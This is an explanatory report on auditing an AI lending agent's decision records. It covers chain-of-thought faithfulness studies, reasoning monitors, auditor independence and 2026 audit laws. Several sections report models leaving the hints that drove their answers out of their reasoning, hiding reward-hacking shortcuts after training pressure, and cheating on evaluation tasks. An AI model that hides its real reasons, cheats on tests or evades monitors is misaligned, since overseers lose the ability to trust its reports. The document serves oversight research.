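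More attempts are likely. Anthropic is working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, in addition to METR. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI, a think tank that promotes frontier AI auditing, plans some pilot audits but does not aim to be the auditor itself. A team with employee-like access for several months could plausibly reach AAL-2 if it spent some of that time re-running the company's own tests.

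## Auditing records of a model's reasoning

The auditor's opinion on the lender's log did not settle whether the reasoning text reflects what drove each decision. The tamper-evident log shows that nobody has edited the text in record 0417302 since 12 May. But even authentic text can be misleading, because a model generates its reasoning one fragment at a time, like any other text, and that reasoning need not match the calculations inside the model that produced the answer.

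According to the record, the agent declined the applicant because repayments would be 36.8% of income. That may be the full reason, or the agent may have already decided before giving the affordability argument, and would have declined anyway because of the late payment 14 months earlier. The text of the record could be identical in both cases.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and later explanations

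Three kinds of text often go by the name "reasoning", and an auditor has to establish which one the log contains.

| Kind | Where it comes from | Example for record 0417302 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | The model writes it before giving its answer. | "Repayments would total $790 + $265.71 = $1,055.71, which is 36.8% of income." |
| Summary | Software, often a second model, condenses the raw reasoning for users. | "Checked income and debts. The loan looks unaffordable." |
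| Later explanation | A model writes it afterwards, when somebody asks for a reason. | "We declined your application because of your existing debts and payment history." |

Summarising a model's reasoning adds another step at which the text can change. In the forum post *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, a developer described asking Google's model for the capital of France and getting a summary that included "Seriously? That's basic geography." The developer could not tell from the summary whether the rudeness came from the model's raw reasoning or from the summarising. If a model were assessing a loan application, summarising could also remove a mention of the applicant's neighbourhood.

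Explanations the agent gives later are even weaker evidence. Suppose the applicant complains in August and the lender asks the agent why it said no. The agent has no memory of May beyond the log, so it composes a plausible reason from that. The explanation in the table cites payment history, but in its raw reasoning the agent had dismissed payment history as irrelevant under the policy.

### Experiments with planted hints

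Researchers can't observe a model's true reasons for an answer directly, but they can introduce one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

In the best-known experiments of this kind, published in 2025, Anthropic's researchers used six types of hint, including a remark that an expert favours one answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long, thorough-looking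 argument is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced it.

When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model came to use them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Among those runs, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged the hint better than its size did.

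These percentages depend heavily on the marking method. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to an expert's authority, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict.

The companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the raw reasoning with the user-facing answer in 10,506 cases where the model had followed a misleading hint. This time Young simply searched each text for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

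| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In both the raw reasoning and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the raw reasoning | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a relevant word, although 93% of the raw reasoning did. An auditor who saw only the answers would have missed the hint.

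Searching for words is a crude method because a model can write "sequence" in a biology question without referring to any hint, or mention the professor but give no sign of relying on the professor's view. This may be why only 53.9% of expert hints were acknowledged in *Lie to Me*, while they appeared somewhere in the text in about 98% of cases in the companion paper. Still, the gap between raw reasoning and answers is so large that better marking would probably not remove it.

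Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a lending agent behaved similarly, an auditor who tested it with only one sort of hint would badly misjudge how often it acknowledges hints in general.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions, not just on those with artificially planted hints. Some answers depended on a plainly illogical step that the model presented as sound. In a fresh session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its own answers in which humans had confirmed such a step, but also 40 of the 56 in which they had not. A model's review of its own reasoning would therefore not be much use to an auditor.

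### When the text is informative

The hints in Anthropic's tests were very simple. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no strong reason to expect the hint to appear in its reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) first reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then made the hints harder.

METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems, so that a model could not guess the right answer. It wrote 131 clues, some of which took several steps to decode. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the text plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue.

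This is impressive, but METR used a fairly relaxed standard. In METR's own example, a model claims to have learned in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. That text would pass because it contains all of the clue's arithmetic, even though the dream is nonsense. Under a stricter standard that required models to mention the clue, they did not do so reliably, even for complex clues.

METR also used OpenAI's o3 to read the model's reasoning and judge, without seeing the clue, whether the model had used it. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used the clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those in which it had not. Specialists spent 119 hours trying to write prompts that would defeat these checks, and the results held up against modest attempts to do so.

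Those rates would still produce a lot of false alarms in the lender's log. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,000,000 decisions relied on something the policy forbids. If a detector performed as well on loans as o3 did on mathematics, it would flag:

`real cases = 0.993 × 1,000 = 993`

`false alarms = 0.038 × 999,000 = 37,962`

Only about one in 39 flagged records would be a true positive. Still, reviewing the flagged records at one minute each would take one person 81 working days, compared with more than eight years for the whole log. The detector would therefore be useful for choosing which records to investigate, but far too unreliable to prove misconduct by itself.

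More recent work supports the distinction between simple and complex influences. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a benchmark on which monitors had more trouble with a cue that mainly affected the final answer than with a condition that shaped the steps leading to it. For the lender, this means a figure such as 36.8% will probably appear in the text, because the model has to calculate it. A bias against a neighbourhood requires no calculation, so it could easily influence a decision without appearing in the text.

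### Training that taught a model to keep quiet

Training can also make reasoning text less informative. OpenAI, for example, trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and discourages others. If the system that assigns rewards has access to the reasoning text, the model may learn to change that text without changing its behaviour.

Google found signs of this when it analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

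During the training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning text. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and the total rose by the same 26%, it took 126 at the end, 46 of them silently. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though total shortcuts had risen by about a quarter and silent ones had roughly quadrupled.

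Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is decent evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But this is a single comparison on a small run, reported by the company that did the training.

The same sentence in two logs can therefore deserve different amounts of trust. The absence of any mention of neighbourhoods is mild evidence that they played no part if nothing in training acted on the reasoning text, but almost no evidence if training penalised such mentions. A reader can't tell from the text which case applies, and the lender probably doesn't know either. It bought the agent from a software firm, which may have built it on another company's model, and either company could have trained the reasoning.

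### METR's reliance on OpenAI's assurances

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped to show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the scores nor the review of the reasoning was misleading.

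METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not hiding its abilities because its reasoning showed little sign of it. This inference depended on training not having taught the model to conceal such signs, and METR had to rely on OpenAI's word for that.

The published version gave readers only part of what OpenAI had told METR. Sato, a METR researcher, said the redactions covered further details and the specific language of the checklist, and some longer extracts from the reasoning. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

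METR published a summary of similar assurances from OpenAI with its later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true and had not independently verified them.

METR was open about this and may have had no better option. But the label "third-party audited" alone would not distinguish what METR examined from what OpenAI told it. A more accurate label would be "third-party assessment of the reasoning text; training history self-reported by OpenAI". A developer's account of its training could also be honest but wrong, if the developer had not noticed that some reward or penalty was acting on the reasoning.

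In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to its raw reasoning and OpenAI's updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR took some comfort from the result because it suggested that OpenAI's practices, including not training against the reasoning text, left bad behaviour visible. METR could become more worried if future models seemed better behaved, since those models might only have learned to avoid detection. It thought ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

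OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Testing the reasoning in record 0417302

Although an auditor can't read a model's true reasons, it can test four things about the text:

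- whether it is raw and complete
- whether its steps match the tool calls
- whether changing a stated reason changes the outcome
- whether training rewarded or penalised what it contained

To check that the logged reasoning is raw and complete, the auditor compares its length with the number of reasoning tokens the model provider billed for the request. The reasoning in record 0417302 is about 40 words long, which would be fewer than 100 tokens. If the bill showed 1,900 tokens, the log would contain a summary or a fragment, but the bill for this record matches the length of the text.

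Text of matching length could still have been rewritten, so the auditor resubmits its 20 dummy applications, captures the provider's replies before they reach the lender's log, and confirms that the log stores them word for word. This shows that the logging works properly in September, and the auditor checks the software's change history to see whether it worked the same way in May.

Even complete text may not cover all of a model's reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), relaying other outlets' reports, described a technique called "recurrent depth" that would let OpenAI's Astra model work partly outside the usual sequence of written steps. A log of everything such a model wrote could still miss much of its reasoning, so the auditor should ask whether the agent's model uses anything similar, and should certify only that the text is complete.

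**Agreement with the tool calls.** The text includes an income of $2,870, existing repayments of $790, a new repayment of $265.71 and a late payment, and all four appear in the tool results. The 35% limit and the rule about old late payments don't come from any tool, so the auditor looks for them in the agent's instructions and finds both. Software can run most of these comparisons on all 1,000,000 records.

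This test is good at catching invented work. If the text had included "I confirmed the applicant's job with the employer", the auditor would have found no such call. The test can't detect a reason that the text leaves out.

**The effect of a stated reason.** The auditor replays the application with version 3.2, using the saved tool results from May so that nothing else changes. It lowers the existing repayments from $790 to $690, which brings total repayments to 33.3% of income. Under the policy, the agent should now approve the loan. The auditor also tries both repayment amounts without the late payment, and runs each of the four combinations 100 times because the agent's answers can vary.

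| Existing repayments | Late payment on file | Repayments as a share of income | Decision under the policy | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $790 | Yes | 36.8% | Decline | 0 |
| $790 | No | 36.8% | Decline | 0 |
| $690 | Yes | 33.3% | Approve | 62 |
| $690 | No | 33.3% | Approve | 99 |

The stated reason holds up for this applicant, because the agent declines at 36.8% with or without a late payment. But the late payment clearly matters for applicants just under the limit, despite the agent's written reasoning that it doesn't count. In 30 of the 38 wrongful refusals, the agent vaguely cites "overall affordability" and doesn't mention the late payment. Reading the reasoning alone would not have revealed this effect, so the auditor recommends that the lender look for real applicants who were wrongly refused in the same way.

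The auditor can also edit the reasoning, for example by changing "36.8%" to "33.8%" in the saved text and letting the model continue from there. If the model now approves the loan, its decision depends on the written reasoning. If it still declines, it may have settled on the answer before writing the figure, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it without saying so, which would be good reasoning.

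Anthropic's researchers pioneered such edits on earlier Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. Young reports that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Young also cites a finding that reasoning has less influence on the answer after roughly the first 70% to 85% of its length, so the auditor should make its edits early in the text. The auditor also needs the model provider's cooperation, because many services don't let customers alter raw reasoning.

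**Training history.** The auditor asks the agent's developer and the model's developer whether the reasoning text was an input to any reward, penalty or filter during training, even by accident. The best evidence would be the training settings and the instructions given to whatever assigned the rewards. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors of frontier developers should be able to see non-public information about training processes, among other things, but a lender's auditor has much less leverage over a large AI company.

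Suppose the agent's developer had deducted points whenever the reasoning mentioned an applicant's neighbourhood. The reasoning in record 0417302 doesn't mention one, and almost no other record in the log would either. The auditor would have to disregard the missing mentions and replay applications with different addresses to see whether the decisions changed.

In this case, both developers reply in writing that nothing in training acted on the content of the reasoning, but neither lets the auditor examine the settings. The auditor can report these replies only as self-reported.

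### Useful evidence or false confidence

METR makes a good case for keeping and checking these records. Its results suggest that a model often has to write things down to do complicated tasks, and many of the most dangerous things an AI system could do, such as planning sabotage, are complicated. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint tests treat an incomplete account as a false one, even though any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the texts that failed the hint tests were faithful by other measures.

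Missing bad behaviour can also distort estimates of a model's capabilities. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust, but an evaluator who failed to notice the cheating would have reported the higher one.

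The opposing worry is that people already trust reasoning text too much, and that an auditor's signature will make them trust it more. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent research papers that used written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% in medical AI and 63% in work on autonomous systems, although these figures come from only 42 and 27 papers. If specialists make this mistake, a busy loan buyer probably will too.

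Models may also be better at controlling their written reasoning than anyone realises. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly on a test of this ability, but the test didn't exist when Google released the model. An auditor working at the time would have had no reason to discount the model's written reasoning.

Both sides have a point, but they mostly have different uses of the text in mind. If the agent gives an applicant's neighbourhood as a reason to decline, auditors have a strong reason to investigate, but a million records without such a passage are much weaker evidence that the agent treats neighbourhoods fairly. Auditing reasoning records is therefore worthwhile for finding problems, but it is dangerous to treat a clean result as proof that there are none.

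### Wording for the label

The lender's auditor can vouch for the text without vouching for it as the cause of any decision. After repeating the replay test on 50 declined applications, it adds this to its report:

> In our opinion, the reasoning text in the lender's decision records for April to June 2026 is the raw text that the model generated before each decision, and is complete in all material respects. The figures in the text match the recorded tool calls. In 46 of 50 declined applications that we replayed, removing the main stated reason changed the decision to an approval. In some applications near the 35% limit, an old late payment affected the decision although it did not appear in the text. The developers of the agent and its model state that training neither rewarded nor penalised the content of the reasoning text, but we did not verify this. We give no opinion on whether the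 text reports the true cause of any decision.

For the label on the file itself, a shorter version will do:

> A third-party audit found with reasonable assurance that the reasoning text is authentic, raw and complete. The training history is self-reported by the developers. The reasoning text is not certified as the cause of any decision.

The lender should avoid phrases such as "verified reasoning" and "audited explanation", because most people would think the auditor had confirmed why the agent decided as it did. It should also attach the short label to each record it sends out individually. An applicant who requests record 0417302 will probably never see the audit report, and is the person most likely to read the reasoning text as the real reason for the refusal.

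## Who may act as auditor: competence, independence and pay

An auditor's signature tells the bank very little if the auditor was incompetent or was hoping for the lender's next contract. Suppose that in August, before the audit began, the lender had proposed four candidates:

| Candidate | Background | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Designed the lender's logging system last year | $120,000 |
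| Accounting firm | Has audited company accounts for 30 years, but has never tested an AI model | $100,000 |
| Testing laboratory | Evaluates AI models for a living | $60,000, plus $100,000 if the loan sale goes ahead |
| Specialist audit firm | Employs accountants and model evaluators, and has no other business with the lender | $140,000 |

The bank should reject the consultancy and refuse the laboratory's terms. It could accept the accounting firm if the firm brought in people who can test models. The specialist firm costs the most and is probably the best choice.

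Some of the reasons appear in three state laws passed in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest AI developers to be audited every year from 2028. California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, and its SB 813 creates an official designation for auditors with demonstrated expertise. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026) contain the enacted California texts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, so some details may differ from the act the governor signed in July.

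### Technical competence

The accounting firm knows how to draw a sample, test a control and get evidence from a credit bureau. Those skills cover most of the work of auditing the lender's log, but much less of the work of auditing its reasoning records. An accountant could have matched every figure in record 0417302 to its source and still missed the effect of the old late payment, which the auditor found only by replaying the application 400 times.

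An auditor of reasoning records therefore needs people who can design such experiments, know how often models leave influences out of their written reasoning, and can estimate how many of a detector's warnings are false. Few accountants have these skills, and few model evaluators know how to test whether a company's staff follow its procedures. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI audits need both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of a system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict entry requirements, but the point seems right.

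AB 1405 requires the people assigned to an audit to collectively have the knowledge and skills it needs, including any specialist expertise. SB 315 requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Both let an auditor hire outside specialists, which is sensible while there are so few of them. The person who signs the conclusion still has to understand the specialists' work well enough to challenge it.

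The bank could also test the candidate auditors by giving each one 50 made-up records with five planted errors, along with a small agent that secretly penalises one group of applicants. It would probably learn more from a few days of such tests than from a list of qualifications.

An auditor's skill is of limited use without information about training. The lender's auditor had to accept written statements from the developers of the agent and its model that training had not acted on the reasoning text. Under SB 315, the auditor of a large frontier developer must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer must publish. But the audit concerns compliance with the law, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to show its reward settings to an auditor judging its reasoning records.

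Financial auditors have partly solved a similar problem. Many companies use the same outside payroll provider, and it would be wasteful for every company's auditor to inspect it, so one auditor examines the provider's controls and writes a report that the others can use. An auditor with access to a model developer's training settings could do the same for reasoning text, and the auditors of a thousand lenders could then cite its report.

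### Financial ties, old jobs and new ones

The consultancy would be judging its own work. If the logging system it designed had dropped 60 applications, reporting the gap would mean admitting a mistake. AB 1405 prohibits an audit that requires the auditor to evaluate anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee. AB 1405 also prohibits financial, business or employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

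People who move between the two organisations can create the same problem. Under AB 1405, an audit firm may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months and had a material part in the subject of the audit. An engineer who maintained the lender's log until March could not work on a September audit, but the firm could still do the audit with other staff. Someone who left the lender's marketing department in August could join the audit team.

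The rule on future jobs is weaker. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version only bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they take part in the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the auditee a few days later. This is a concern in AI because developers can often pay evaluators far more than audit firms can. The bank could restore the 12-month bar by contract.

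SB 315 forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The engrossed text has no specific rule about former employees or auditors reviewing their own work. However, the audit report must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages conflicts.

An evaluator can also depend on a company that pays it nothing, as METR's reluctance to publish some unflattering claims about developers showed. If the evaluator needs the company's cooperation for its next study, it has something to lose by offending the company.

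### Why a fixed fee is not enough

The testing laboratory would earn $60,000 if the sale fell through and $160,000 if it went ahead, so the bank would have trouble believing a favourable conclusion, however honest the laboratory's staff are. SB 315 forbids developers to make payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results, and SB 813 has California consider the same rule when it decides which auditors to designate. AB 1405 has no such rule for registered auditors, but a bonus for a clean report would probably break its general ban on interests that impair independence.

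A fixed fee removes only the most obvious incentive. Suppose the specialist firm makes a profit of $30,000 on each quarterly audit and hopes to keep the lender as a client for five years:

`future profit = 20 × $30,000 = $600,000`

If an unfavourable conclusion had a 50% chance of losing the client, it would cost the firm an expected $300,000. The firm's income depends on the result even though no single payment does.

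Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required annual environmental audits of industrial plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half continued under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

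- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a separate team to repeat a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The team also repeated measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

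Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same audit firms often worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

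This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, since they introduced the changes together. Assigning auditors at random, for example, might have achieved little if nobody had repeated their measurements.

The result should carry over fairly well to tracing loan records, because a second auditor can ask the bureau what it returned for record 0417302, just as a second team can put a probe in a chimney. If an auditor had invented 30 of its 299 traces, a random recheck of 20 of the 299 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one invented trace.

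The Gujarat scheme would be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign at random, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Random assignment might also send a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks. Much of the work calls for judgement, so two competent, honest auditors can disagree about whether a risk is "very low". Each recheck would require the developer to show its secrets to another group of outsiders. Rechecking the more mechanical parts, such as test scores and counts of incidents, would be easier.

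There are several ways to pay for an audit, and all have drawbacks.

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | The auditee | The auditor wants to be hired again. |
| The auditee, through a central fund | A regulator, perhaps by lottery | Somebody has to run the fund honestly and match auditors' skills to the work. |
| The party relying on the audit | The same party | It may want a low price or a reason to bargain, and others can use the result for free. |
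| The government | The government | The budget may not cover enough skilled staff. |

For a single sale, the bank can get much of the benefit cheaply. It could choose the auditor and, before the work starts, have the lender put the full $140,000 in an account that neither the bank nor the lender controls. The auditor would then be paid regardless of what it found, and would have no reason to expect the lender to choose it next time.

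### Secure access and working papers

An auditor needs access to confidential records and must keep them secure. SB 315 lets developers impose security rules on auditors, such as requiring them to work on the premises or restricting note-taking and copying. SB 813 requires California to consider cybersecurity lapses when it sets procedures for suspending an auditor's designation.

These restrictions can conflict with the need for working papers, the auditor's own record of what it examined and found. Without working papers, nobody can later tell a careful audit from an invented one. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep, for at least ten years, whatever is needed to show the basis of their results. An auditor who had worked under a strict Illinois-style ban on taking notes or removing material might have nothing to keep. One solution is to store the working papers in a sealed archive on the developer's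 premises and give the auditor a hash of them. The developer then couldn't alter the papers without detection, but it could still destroy them, so the contract would need a penalty for that.

AB 1405 also requires the audit report to disclose any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. This may be the most useful rule for readers. If the lender's auditor could not reach the mail company, for example, the bank would learn from the report that nobody had compared the recorded decisions with the letters.

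Auditors can also fake their working papers. In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the accounting firm BF Borgers had broken auditing standards in work that companies used in more than 1,500 filings. Staff had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates. The firm agreed to a $12 million penalty and a permanent suspension from this work.

### Someone to inspect and remove auditors

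The auditee is unlikely to complain about an easy audit, and readers of the report usually can't tell that it was easy. The auditor's staff are often the only people who know. Under AB 1405, auditors may not stop employees from reporting violations to the state or retaliate against those who do. The whistleblower section of the engrossed SB 315 protects certain employees of the developer but does not mention employees of the auditor.

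Under AB 1405, California's Government Operations Agency may investigate a registered auditor after receiving a complaint. It can then refer the case to the Attorney General and, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, remove the auditor from the registry. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency passes the case to the state's accountancy board instead. Accountants who follow their profession's rules also count as meeting the law's independence and competence standards, so the accounting profession will largely decide whether a firm like the second candidate knows enough about AI.

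The law does not require routine inspections, which can find bad work that nobody has reported. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires firms that audit public companies to be inspected every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least every three years otherwise.

A dispute about security certification suggests why an auditor's independence matters. Delve is a start-up that sells software for getting through security audits, including SOC 2, in which an accountant reports on a company's security controls. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that the company fabricated evidence and generated auditors' conclusions for firms that simply approved them. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), hundreds of companies could be relying on worthless reports if the accusations are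 accurate. Delve denied the accusations, saying that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

The accusation is anonymous, so it is itself an unverified record. But the arrangement it describes would be hard for a customer to detect, because the report would carry an outside auditor's signature and the customer would need the working papers to tell whether the auditor had done anything before signing. The lender's bank should therefore reserve the right to inspect those papers.

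### What the 2026 laws cover

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 315 uses the same size thresholds as California's SB 53. California instead regulated the auditors without creating a general duty to hire one.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
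|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large frontier developers must have an annual audit from 2028. | AI auditors must register from 2029 to sell or conduct covered audits. | The state must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. |
| Subject of the work | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | Risks of an AI system or model |
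| Duty to hire an auditor | Yes | No | No |
| Former staff of the auditee | No specific rule, but reports disclose conflicts | 12-month bar for people who worked on the subject of the audit | Conflicts must be identified and managed |
| Pay | May not depend on results | Must be reasonable and not impair independence | Market rates, and may not depend on results |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | The auditee | No rule for individual reports, but organisations report yearly on their methods and funding |
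| Action against a bad auditor | No removal procedure | Removal from the registry | Suspension or loss of designation, under procedures still to be written |

A developer that skips the audit Illinois requires faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53's fines, these penalties are small for companies of this size, and embarrassment may deter them more.

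These laws deal mainly with compliance and controls. An Illinois auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, including any promise to test models for dangerous abilities. The auditor could confirm that the tests were run without checking each score, or could find full compliance with a framework that required very little. A developer that passes its annual audit therefore can't label all its test results and logs "third-party audited".

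The lender falls largely outside all three laws. It isn't a frontier developer, and its bank wants to know whether the loan records are accurate, which is a commercial question. AB 1405 would apply only if the audit also assessed controls that the lender needed in order to comply with California law.

Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, but California does not have to open its registry of auditors until January 2029. The first auditors of frontier developers under state law may therefore start work before any state has a list of them.

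### New York City's experience with mandatory audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Anyone who helped to develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the tool's seller, cannot be the auditor.

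For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues checked compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

That 95% may include employers who didn't break the law. Some probably used no automated tools, and others could argue that the law didn't cover theirs, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide this themselves and don't have to publish their decision. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report is exempt or ignoring the law.

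Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

New York's rules for auditors were reasonable, but they had little effect because so few employers published an audit. Illinois should do better on this point because its law applies to only a few well-known companies, so a regulator could easily notice if one published nothing.

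### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors well before Illinois requires it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), from September 29, 2026, sets out four layers of control that companies should have for frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

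The last layer is a good idea, because an auditor who reports to directors has less to fear from the managers whose work it criticises. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

On December 3, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

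Desai's main criticism is that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a large team with full access, and the other might hire the firm that designed its safeguards.

The December commitment also poses a problem because it describes the external auditor's job as helping "to monitor model safety", whereas the accord had called for an assessment of whether the company's controls were working. Someone who monitors a model's behaviour every day is part of those controls and would be a poor choice to judge them. Companies that want both monitoring and assessment should probably hire two firms.

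### Standards for the auditors themselves

Professional standards could fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 17029, published in 2019, covers organisations that verify or validate other people's claims. Verification concerns claims about past events, such as the accuracy of the lender's records from April to June, while validation concerns claims about a future use, such as a prediction that the agent will treat next year's applicants fairly. An organisation may not advise a client on a claim and then verify it. Someone who did not carry out the work must review it before the organisation issues a conclusion.

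This fits records of AI behaviour quite well, but the standard is general. A separate programme would have to specify what a verifier of AI logs must know and how many records it should trace. An accreditation body could then test auditors against both requirements.

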